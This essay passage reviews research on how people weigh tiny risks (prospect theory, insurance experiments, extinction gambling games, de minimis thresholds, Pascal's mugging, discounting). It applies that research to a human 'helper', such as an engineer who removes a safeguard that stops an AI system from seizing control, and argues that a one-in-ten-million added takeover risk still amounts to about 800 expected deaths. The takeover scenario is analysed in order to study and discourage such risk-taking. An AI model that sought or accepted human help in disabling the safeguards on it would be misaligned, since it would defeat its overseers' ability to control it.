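### Overweighting small chances of a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the most influential account of how people choose between gambles. According to prospect theory, people multiply each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight w of a loss that has probability p:

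w(p) = pᶜ ÷ (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

If c is 1, the weight equals the probability. If c is somewhat below 1, the formula inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated c from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median estimate was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With c = 0.69, a 1 percent chance of a loss counts as about 4 percent, a 5 percent chance as 11 percent, and a 95 percent chance as only 85 percent. The typical student thought a 1 percent chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is only $4.

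If the formula held for much smaller probabilities, people would treat a one-in-ten-million chance as about one in 68,000, nearly 150 times its true size. There is little reason to trust the formula at such small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman said that it fits well between 5 and 95 percent, and they expected people to avoid risking unlikely losses only when the outcomes are not extreme. The students' losses were also hypothetical, since their pay didn't depend on their choices.

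Even exaggerating the probability this much might not make a helper care enough. On the curve for war death tolls, eight billion deaths feel about 1,500 times as bad as one. To a helper who followed that curve and also exaggerated the probability 150-fold, the act would feel about a fiftieth as bad as one death.

The exaggeration also depends on the starting risk. The formula inflates a small chance when the alternative is no chance at all. But if a helper thinks of the total risk of a takeover rising from 10 percent to 10.00001 percent, the formula gives the increase almost no extra weight, because around 10 percent the weight rises about as fast as the probability. The same act therefore gets about 150 times more weight if the helper thinks of it as creating a new danger than as adding to an existing one.

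### People who ignore a risk and people who overinsure

A typical response can hide large differences between people. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the probability of the loss ranging from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 percent, where some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1 percent, and it persisted as participants gained experience over 50 rounds.

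*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar experiment with much larger stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people paid nothing, and the rest offered more. The probability of a takeover is extremely vague, so this evidence suggests that people would be less inclined to dismiss it than if they were given an exact, tiny figure.

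The claim that people neglect small risks fits those who bid nothing, but the people who overpay are evidence against it. For an AI takeover, this split may matter more than the average, because an AI system that needs human help might need only a few people in the right jobs who treat the risk as zero, however much everyone else worries.

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Economists have offered several reasons why someone might not insure against a disaster. One is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Another is that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a huge loss doesn't seem much worse than a moderate one. This second explanation resembles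 the flattening curve for deaths and doesn't require people to neglect probability.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people may weigh probabilities correctly but be put off by the effort of finding out what they are. A homeowner who suspects that the risk of a flood is tiny may not think it worth an afternoon to find out the exact figure. This could be sensible when the same homeowner would spend the afternoon and suffer the loss from a wrong guess. An engineer who doesn't look into what a safeguard is for also saves an afternoon, but almost all of the risk falls on other people.

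People may take a small risk more seriously when they see how it accumulates. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, discuss telling people their chance of a loss over many years rather than one. A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. The same arithmetic applies to a helper who takes a one-in-ten-million risk every working day, which adds up to one in 4,000 over ten years, or about 2,500 working days. It is less clear whether telling people the accumulated risk has a lasting effect.

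### Learning about risks from experience

People in these experiments mostly read or heard the probabilities. In everyday life, people often learn about a risk by taking it repeatedly and seeing what happens. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) review research on this kind of learning in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*. It shows that people who learn this way choose as though rare events were less likely than they are. Prospect theory predicts the opposite for probabilities that people read about.

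People neglect small risks partly because they rarely experience the bad outcome. Someone who takes a 1 percent risk 20 times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it, in which case their experience is the same as if there were no risk. Even people who have also read the exact probability often rely more on their own experience. According to a review of research on natural hazards cited by Maier, Harris and colleagues, personal experience strongly affects how risky people think a hazard is, while its likelihood has little effect.

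Nobody has experienced an AI takeover. An engineer who has removed a dozen safeguards without incident has a dozen experiences suggesting that removing them is safe, but the outcome would almost certainly have been the same if each removal had carried a one-in-ten-million risk. Extinction is an even harder case because nobody can live through it and then judge its probability. If people underweight risks they have never experienced, extinction should be among those they underweight most.

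Other research, however, has found that people give extra weight to extreme outcomes, whether they have read about them or experienced them. This may be because people have limited time to think and do well to concentrate on the outcomes that matter most. They might therefore give extra weight to extinction, but Maier, Harris and colleagues concluded that the existing research made it very hard to predict whether people would be reckless or cautious about it.

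In 2018 Perfors and Van Dam had people choose between lotteries, some of which included a very rare event that would wipe out their earnings so far. When only the riskier lottery carried this risk, people avoided it even when it was the better choice. When both lotteries carried it, people preferred the riskier one even when it was the worse choice. Participants had to fix all their choices in advance, so they could not learn as they went. Still, a helper who thinks a takeover could happen whatever they do is in a situation like the second one, where people became more reckless.

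### Raising the risk to bystanders

Insurance and lotteries concern people's own money. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports seven online studies of how people judge an act that endangers others, all about a man called Harry. In the first, Harry can save two people who will otherwise certainly die, but his plan raises the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. On average, the plan causes one death and prevents two, whatever the bystanders' initial risk. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

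The table compares their answers with the weight that prospect theory's formula for losses would give each rise.

| Rise in the bystanders' risk of death | Weight of the rise under the formula | Average support for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 percent | 29 points | 1.55 |
| 25 to 50 percent | 16 points | 1.19 |
| 50 to 75 percent | 17 points | 0.89 |
| 75 to 100 percent | 37 points | −0.55 |

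People objected least to a rise in a stranger's risk of death when the rise started from zero. If they had weighed that risk as the graduate students weighed losses of money, they would have objected more to this rise than to either of the two in the middle. Support fell steadily as the rise moved closer to certain death, and it still fell when the researchers left out the plan that made the deaths certain.

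In the second study, the researchers varied the final risk and the size of the increase. Plans that left the bystanders with a 50 percent risk averaged 1.27, and plans that left them with a 100 percent risk averaged −1.18. Doubling the increase from 25 to 50 points made no reliable difference, although it doubled the expected deaths. Most participants could recall both the starting and the final risk, and their answers followed the same pattern, so they had noticed how much risk Harry added but gave it little weight.

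Comparing two plans side by side moved people's judgments further from expected harm, whereas it had moved their judgments about refugees and sick children closer. In one comparison, the first plan raised the risk of death for a group of four from 0 to 85 percent, and the second raised it for another group of four from 85 to 100 percent. Each plan would save two people, but the first would add 3.4 expected deaths and the second 0.6. People who saw only one plan supported the two about equally, while those who saw both preferred the first. Ryazanov and colleagues think that people may have a stronger right not to have their death made certain than not to have it made likely. If so, the preference reflects a considered moral view and not simply poor arithmetic.

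The pattern appeared only for harm. The starting level of risk made no difference when Harry killed one bystander to reduce the risk to eight others by 25 points, or when he increased the risk to his own investments instead of people's lives. Most theories of risk rest on results from gambles with money, which may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge harm to others.

A smaller study found no effect of probability. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people to choose between saving some of 50 stranded people for certain and attempting a rescue that would save either all or none, with the same expected number of survivors. Their moral judgments were much the same whether the risky rescue had a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of success, as they were in a second case about spreading or concentrating toxic gas. About half of the 400 participants failed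 an attention check, leaving 201 usable answers. Both sets of findings may be right, because Yeo's participants were comparing a risky option with a safe one, while Harry was adding risk to people who already faced some.

A helper who raises the risk of a takeover from 10 percent to 10.00001 percent leaves everyone far from certain death, so people like those who judged Harry would probably be lenient. They would probably be harsher if the helper thought a takeover was already 90 percent likely, so the excuse that a takeover is coming anyway could count against the helper. These predictions go beyond the studies, in which the smallest increase was 5 percentage points, Harry was saving lives, and nobody was judging their own conduct.

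### Dividing money among extinction risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how people handle several possible causes of extinction at once. Humanity survives only if it survives all of them, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

Suppose that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Its chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. A government can afford either to raise the first chance from 4 to 9 percent or to raise the second from 40 to 80 percent. The second project looks far better, since it adds 40 points rather than five. But the results are

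9% × 40% = 3.6%

4% × 80% = 3.2%

and the first project wins. It multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25, while the second only doubles it. When chances multiply, what matters is the proportion by which a project raises each one, so a small improvement in a very poor chance can be worth more than a large improvement in a good one.

In two experiments, researchers asked American adults to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk and to divide $100 million among three risks. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the full budget would reduce that likelihood. The 2,072 people who completed the task and passed an attention check divided the money too evenly. They were fairly good at favouring the risks that money could reduce most, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers estimated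 that differences in the chance of survival influenced participants' choices only about a quarter as much as the best division required.

Stating the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster didn't help. Telling participants the exact factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance didn't help either, even though that factor is nearly the answer. In that version, 59 percent of participants failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk, so that they don't have to do the multiplication themselves.

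Participants in this experiment spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the worst risks, so the results do not support the idea that people ignore the smaller risks on a list. But hardly any of the risks were small in the ordinary sense. In one example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter that multiplying the chances of survival makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10 percent more than the same improvement in the second.

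The expected harm from a helper's act is also slightly lower if something unrelated might kill everyone anyway. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the act adds 720 expected deaths instead of 800. The figure would be negligible only if some other catastrophe were nearly certain.

### Games in which players can lose everything

In the Extinction Gambling Task, Maier, Harris and colleagues had people play for small amounts of real money instead of dividing an imaginary budget. Players chose 100 times between a safe lottery, with an even chance of winning a penny, and a risky one, with a 47.5 percent chance of winning ten pence and a 5 percent chance of "extinction". Players who went extinct could win nothing more. In one version they kept what they had already won, and in the other they lost it.

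Someone who ignored the 5 percent risk would choose the risky lottery every time and have about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving all 100 rounds. When players could keep their winnings, 23 percent survived, compared with 10 percent under the strategy that earns the most on average, so they were too cautious. When they could not keep their winnings, 57 percent survived, which was not reliably different from the best strategy's 67 percent. This surprised the researchers, because finding that strategy takes a computer. These results are among the clearest evidence against the claim that people neglect small risks, though the study had only 157 players and the stakes were a few pounds at most.

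*Decision making under extinction risk* reports that players in later experiments with the task generally chose sensible kinds of strategy, but took chances to win back what they had lost, responded too little to how much was at stake, and overlooked what they could still earn if they survived. Overlooking future earnings resembles the way most people, when asked about human extinction, leave out the generations that would never be born.

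*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes another game, in which players could pay to reduce the danger. In each of 100 rounds, they faced a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance of losing their whole bonus and earning nothing more. Every two pence they spent in a round halved that round's risk. Even if every round had carried the lowest risk, a player who never paid would have had only an 8 percent chance of reaching the end.

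The best amount to spend rises with the risk. Each payment of two pence halves the remaining risk, so the first payment reduces a 10 percent risk by 5 points but a 2.5 percent risk by only 1.25 points. Three payments bring a 10 percent risk down to 1.25 percent, the same level that one payment reaches from 2.5 percent. So with the same amount at stake, a player who finds it worth paying exactly once at 2.5 percent should pay twice at 5 percent and three times at 10 percent. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and more of them went extinct than would have with the best strategy.

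The players overspent on the smallest risk rather than neglecting it. Their mistake was to treat different risks too much alike, as people do when they offer about the same sum to save 2,000 birds or 200,000. But the smallest risk in the game was still 250,000 times as large as the risk one helper adds. Some people bid nothing for insurance even when the risk was 1 percent, and many more would probably ignore a chance of one in ten million. These games can't show how many would, and whether they would be wrong to ignore it is a separate question.

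### What the public thinks of the chance of extinction

Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate the probability themselves. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China across five studies. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to be about 30 percent for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority.

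With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to think of another problem that threatens more. Judged by expected harm, people who believe the 5 percent figure seem to require much too high a probability before they make preventing extinction the top priority. But they may put other problems first because society knows how to solve them. Participants did consider preventing extinction a priority and wanted society to spend far more on it. They seem to have treated it as one important issue among several, and reasoned arguments did little to change their minds.

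The 5 percent figure is unreliable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* mentions several online studies that Spencer Greenberg conducted in 2017, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001 percent to 1 percent. The highest median is 100,000 times the lowest, a far larger difference than any distortion prospect theory's formula produces. Someone who would respond sensibly if told the risk was 5 percent may still do nothing about extinction, because their own estimate is closer to one in ten million.

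## Whether a very small chance may be treated as zero

Some people treat a one-in-ten-million risk as zero, and several philosophers think they may. According to the de minimis principle, people may ignore risks below some very small probability. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." Regulators had a practical reason to adopt the idea. As the philosopher Avram Hiller explains in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, almost any food might raise the risk of cancer by a tiny amount, so the law can't sensibly ban every food that does.

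Expected harm is a sum over every possible outcome, with no threshold below which a probability is treated as zero. A large enough harm can therefore dominate the sum however unlikely it is. Defenders of the de minimis principle think this is a flaw.

### The argument for a threshold

Their argument has three premises:

1. Almost everything people do carries some minute chance of causing an enormous harm.
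2. If harms count in proportion to their probability, an enormous harm can outweigh every ordinary consideration, even when its probability is minute.
3. It is reasonable to make ordinary choices on ordinary grounds.

If all three are true, reasonable people may leave some chances out of the sum.

The first premise is hard to deny. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, borrows a case about someone choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one runs past diplomatic buildings, so a driver who takes it is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and set off a nuclear war. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a global catastrophe, and mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in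 Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War.

The second premise leads to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) gives a version in which a stranger demands your wallet and says he will order a nuclear strike if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, and the war would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet causes several deaths in expectation, so by that reckoning you should hand it over. Assigning a lower probability doesn't help, because the stranger can always threaten something worse.

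Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to accept this kind of reasoning without limit. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability p above zero and any finite value u, there is some larger value U such that a chance p of U is better than u for certain. Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because the chance of U has the higher expected value whenever U exceeds u ÷ p. Applied to harms, the same reasoning makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of more than a trillion deaths worse than one certain death.

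For the third premise, Bradley Monton points to what happens to people who follow expected value wherever it leads. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that they will needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". One of his examples is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected prize is

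(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected money would pay everything they owned to play once, and half the time they would win $2. Monton concludes that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake.

Smith makes the weaker claim that people may, but need not, ignore some risks. He also thinks a threshold reconciles two common preferences. Many people would refuse to kill an innocent person to prevent any number of mild headaches, yet would drive to a pharmacy to cure one friend's headache, knowing they might hit somebody on the way. If every headache counts equally, the formula can represent the refusal only by making a death infinitely bad. An infinite harm is still infinite when multiplied by a tiny probability, so the drive would be wrong too. Someone who ignores the tiny risk can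 have both preferences, though a critic may reply that the refusal is the mistake.

Hiller defends the more modest view that, because nobody has time to consider every small risk, anyone who is already reasonably ignoring one consideration may ignore others of equal or lesser weight. For example, someone who ignores the risk of a scald when boiling water for tea may also ignore the harm from the greenhouse gases. Hiller doesn't think drivers can use the same excuse, because the climate harm from driving isn't clearly smaller than the harm from crashes. American cars are involved in about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and he estimates that their emissions over that distance shorten other people's lives by a total of between 17 and 220 years.

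Hiller's shortcut is of little use to a helper, because it compares how much considerations weigh, not just how probable they are. An engineer reasonably ignores many small hazards at work, such as the chance that a colleague will trip over a cable, but none of them carries anywhere near 800 expected deaths. The shortcut is also meant to save people from having to think about a risk, and a helper, by definition, already knows about this one.

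### Parfit's nuclear engineer

Derek Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore a tiny chance without asking how many people it affects. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a short letter to a philosophy journal, answered writers who had said that a single vote is too unlikely to matter. He took an estimate that one vote in an American presidential election had a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result. There were then 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was

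(average benefit to each American × 200,000,000) ÷ 100,000,000 − the costs of voting

The vote was worth casting if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half of what the vote cost.

Parfit then turned to accidental deaths, and allowed that someone might sensibly disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But few people would excuse a nuclear engineer who disregarded the same chance of killing a million. A rule based only on probability can't distinguish the two cases, but their expected harms differ: a millionth of a death in the first and one death in the second. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) considers ignoring a 0.002 percent chance of a million deaths, which equals 20 expected deaths, morally akin to ignoring 20 certain ones.

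Monton could answer by setting his threshold below one in a million, so that the engineer has to consider the risk. But the same objection applies to any threshold high enough to be useful to a helper. A threshold of one in 8 billion would be fairly harmless, because nobody could use it to ignore more than one expected death among people now alive, but a helper who adds a chance of one in ten million would be far above it. Excusing that helper would require a threshold above one in ten million, which would also allow people to ignore hundreds of expected deaths.

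Parfit's example doesn't settle the mugger's case. Large numbers make up for small chances in both, yet most people still wouldn't hand over their wallets. Perhaps the answer depends on how small the chance is. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to probabilities of one in a million or more. Häggström thinks that a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization is hardly worth worrying about. For a one-in-a-million chance, he calculates 8,000 expected deaths and says that the figure deserves very serious weight. He won't call such a risk forbidden on that ground alone, because decision theorists agree so little about multiplying tiny chances by huge harms. The helper's chance, one in ten million, is ten times smaller than one in a million and 10²³ times larger than 10⁻³⁰.

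### Dividing a risk until nothing is left

Whether a danger falls below the threshold can also depend on whether people describe it as one outcome or several. Smith imagines a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally dangerous. If the threshold is one in 15,000, the homeowner can't ignore the chance of releasing asbestos. But the chance of releasing each kind is one in 20,000, so the homeowner may ignore both if they are considered separately.

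Pruss (2022) shows that a rule of ignoring outcomes below some probability threshold can exclude every outcome. Suppose you will receive a number of dollars chosen at random from −1 up to some enormous number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each possible payoff has such a tiny probability that someone following the rule would ignore them all. Pruss regards this as a reason to amend the rule rather than abandon it.

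Smith's own solution is to let people ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would take a lot of explaining given the evidence, rather than outcomes that are sufficiently improbable. Probability still determines how much the remaining outcomes count. He compares a drive to the shops with a lottery in which an innocent person dies if someone draws the one marked ticket from a barrel. With enough blank tickets, a death in the lottery is less likely than a fatal accident on the drive. But Smith thinks nobody may ignore the death in the lottery, however many tickets there are, because the marked ticket could come up as easily as any other, whereas a fatal accident on a short, familiar drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes.

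Smith's theory deals with the asbestos case because an outcome that could happen in two ways is as normal as the more normal of the two, so nobody can divide a normal outcome into parts that are all abnormal. But Smith raises another case that his theory handles badly. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, and if any one of them fails, the roof falls. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal, and the collapse is no more normal than the failures that could cause it. The theory could therefore let a tenant ignore the risk of collapse, even if each support had an independent 3 percent chance of failing, which would give the roof a 46 percent chance of falling. Smith leaves the problem open.

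It isn't obvious whether a takeover would count as abnormal. That depends on the evidence a person has. Smith says that a traveller with no symptoms may ignore the possibility of having Lyme disease, but that an infection would need less explanation if the traveller had found a tick bite. An engineer who knows that a safeguard is there because the system might try to seize control has similar evidence. But a takeover would still be an extraordinary event, and Smith accepts that people may sometimes ignore even extremely severe harms.

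### Adding up risks that each pass the test

The roof is dangerous because small risks add up. Suppose that 100,000 people each do something that adds one in ten million to the probability of a takeover. Together they add

100,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/100

or about 1 percent. If the takeover would kill everyone, that comes to 80 million expected deaths. With a threshold of one in a million, every one of the 100,000 may treat their own addition as zero, though the total is 10,000 times the threshold.

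Small risks also add up when one person repeats an act, just as the yearly risk of a flood adds up for a house. Hiller describes a driver who thinks that the emissions from a journey across the United States are too harmful to ignore, but that those from a short trip can be ignored. This driver could cross the country in short trips from town to town without feeling guilty. Adding up expected harm avoids this result, because the short trips come to the same total as the long journey.

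A defender might say that the threshold should apply to the total. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that this gives up what made the principle attractive. If a new chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and a regulator lets every town of 1,000 people decide whether to ignore it, each town might well do so. But if 5,000 towns ignore it, five people will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is under 1 percent. To avoid this, the regulator would have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with other chemicals that people may introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle either allows a nearly certain death or becomes too hard for ordinary people to use. The second problem is less serious for Smith, who doesn't think saving effort is the main reason to ignore a risk.

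No one has found a convincing threshold below which a chance may be treated as zero. Lundgren and Stefánsson review several proposals, drawing on earlier work by Martin Peterson. A fixed number such as one in a million is arbitrary, because it's hard to see why anyone should ignore a risk of exactly that size but not one a thousandth of a percent larger. Another proposal is to ignore artificial risks no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are worth worrying about, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart.

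Sven Ove Hansson gives a counterexample to the proposal that we may ignore a risk if scientists could never establish afterwards whether it had done harm. He describes three substances that each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point. The first raises it from about 0 to 0.5 percent, and doctors can identify the victims. The second raises it from 1 to 1.5 percent, and doctors can tell that it caused deaths but not which ones. The third raises it from 10 to 10.5 percent, and doctors cannot distinguish its effect from ordinary variation in deaths. The proposal would let us ignore the third substance, although it is as deadly as the other two. A helper who raises the risk of a takeover from 10 to 10.00001 percent is in the same position as someone selling the third substance. The proposal would excuse the helper, who may never learn whether the act mattered.

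### What each side has to accept

Ignoring a very small risk can lead people to choose the worse of two options even when it has no advantage. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an analyst choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer. An analyst who ignores that risk has no reason to prefer the safer paint. Smith suggests using expected harm to break such ties. That rule would stop an engineer from removing a safeguard when removing it had no benefit. But if removing it saved even five minutes, the options would no longer be tied, so the rule would not apply.

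Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that treating a possibility's probability as zero affects every decision the possibility bears on. Someone who did this would refuse to bet on it at any odds. An engineer who really treated the probability of a takeover as zero would see no point in spending even one second on a precaution against it.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any exact procedure for discounting small probabilities leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid this problem.

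But rejecting thresholds is awkward too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that tiny chances of enormous outcomes can outweigh anything certain. It may be timid, meaning that a vastly larger outcome is sometimes not worth a very slightly smaller chance of getting it. Or it may imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

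A 50 percent chance of three deaths seems worse than one certain death, and a 25 percent chance of nine deaths seems worse again. After 20 steps of halving the probability and tripling the deaths, there is about a one in a million chance of about 3.5 billion deaths. If each step makes things worse, that remote chance is worse than one certain death. Anyone who disagrees has to find a step at which tripling the deaths no longer makes up for halving the probability, or else deny that a series of steps, each worse than the last, must end with something worse than the starting point.

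I don't expect everyone to agree with all 20 steps. Someone who dislikes deaths that are sure to happen more than deaths that are only risked might stop at the first.

 A defender of thresholds can therefore admit that the principle has costs and still prefer them to being at the mercy of every mugger.

*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, distinguishes objective chances, which are features of the world like the odds in a fair lottery, from credences, which reflect someone's uncertainty about the world. A person might reasonably ignore a tiny credence but not an equally tiny chance, since the credence may be little more than a guess. The probability of a takeover is a credence, but a helper can arrive at one in ten million without giving a tiny credence to anything except the takeover itself. For example, an engineer might think there is a 90 percent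 chance that the safeguard does nothing and a 10 percent chance that removing it adds one in a million to the risk, which averages to one in ten million. Not knowing which is true is no reason to assume that the safeguard does nothing.

### Why a helper is not facing Pascal's mugger

The mugger's threat is improbable, but many researchers put the total probability of an AI takeover far above any threshold proposed for treating a chance as zero. Häggström, for example, thinks the current risk of AI wiping out humanity is well into double-digit percentages. One person, however, adds only a tiny amount to the probability of a takeover.

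This matters because of how a threshold works. In the standard version that Smith sets out, a person lists the possible outcomes of each action, strikes out those whose probability is below the threshold, and calculates as usual with the rest. If a takeover has a 10 percent probability, it stays on the list whatever the engineer does. Assuming again that it would kill everyone, the expected deaths are

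with the safeguard: 10% × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000

without the safeguard: 10.00001% × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,800

The difference is still 800. The de minimis principle allows people to ignore very unlikely outcomes, but not small differences in the probability of a likely outcome, so it wouldn't excuse a helper who fully accepted it.

To get a very small chance, the helper would have to redescribe the outcome as "a takeover that happens because of what I did", which has a probability of one in ten million. This is the same trick as in the asbestos case. By adding enough detail, anyone can divide every possible takeover into versions that are each too improbable to consider, and then nobody would have to consider a takeover at all.

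The mugger can also name any number of victims, and the case against him rests partly on the suspicion that he chose the number to win the argument. The 800 expected deaths, by contrast, count only people alive now. Adding future generations brings the argument closer to Pascal's mugging. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. With that figure, the helper's one-in-ten-million chance would amount to a billion expected deaths. Häggström has come to think that arguments about AI don't need such figures when everyone alive is already at risk.

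Suppose someone sincerely believes that the total risk of a takeover is one in a billion. Raising a 10 percent risk to 10.00001 percent increases it by one part in a million. If the same act increased a one-in-a-billion risk by the same proportion, it would add about eight millionths of an expected death. This person doesn't need the de minimis principle, because the harm is already negligible under the ordinary calculation.

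Holding the belief sincerely isn't enough, because Smith takes the relevant probabilities to be those that a person's evidence supports. It is also hard to keep the estimate near zero while admitting that it might be wrong. Someone who gives even a 1 percent chance to the view that the risk is 10 percent, and that the act adds one in ten million to it, has to count eight expected deaths. To get below one expected death, they would have to be more than 99.8 percent sure that this view is mistaken.

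### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the explosion could start a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In Häggström's account, most of them thought it probably couldn't, but the stakes were so high that three physicists looked into it more closely. They found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead in July 1945, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

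Häggström takes the report's ending as a sign that the people in charge went ahead with the test without being sure. But the report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so its wording can't show what they had read beforehand.

Writers often add a number to this story. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, supposedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, later denied that there had ever been a real chance of ignition. The physicists' report uses margins of safety and gives no such probability. It would be unwise to treat three in a million as a calculated result or an official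 limit.

As an illustration, about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all would have amounted to about 6,900 expected deaths. Arguing that ending the war sooner was worth that risk would mean weighing it against a benefit, not ignoring it. The physicists didn't ignore it either. Under a strict de minimis rule, a first guess below the threshold would have been reason enough not to ask three of them to check.

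Häggström sees a parallel in the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. According to the report, GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but more research was needed to characterize the risks fully. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no catastrophe followed.

Whether a bomb could ignite the air was a single question about physics, so a safe first test went a long way towards settling it for later bombs of the same kind. A safe release of one AI model is much weaker evidence about the next, which may be able to do things its predecessor could not. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, since advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying this limit to each release separately.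 If every new model carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

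## How delay reduces the weight of a harm

An expected-harm calculation gives a death in thirty years the same weight as a death tomorrow. Economists usually give later costs and benefits less weight, and most people do the same with their own money. If the 800 expected deaths from a helper's act are far enough in the future, discounting can reduce their weight to almost nothing. How far depends on the discount rate, and on whether deaths should be discounted at all.

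### Constant and falling discount rates

Exponential discounting reduces a harm's weight by the same percentage every year. With an annual rate r, a harm t years away gets

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death 10 years from now counts as 0.74 of a present death, a death in 50 years as 0.23, and a death in 100 years as 0.05. Small changes in the rate make a big difference over long periods. A death in 100 years counts as 0.37 of a present death at 1 percent, and as less than 0.01 at 5 percent.

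Hyperbolic discounting reduces the weight quickly at first and more slowly later:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 0.03 a year, the weights after 10, 50 and 100 years are 0.77, 0.40 and 0.25.

People's choices about money often look more hyperbolic than exponential. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would satisfy them as much as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

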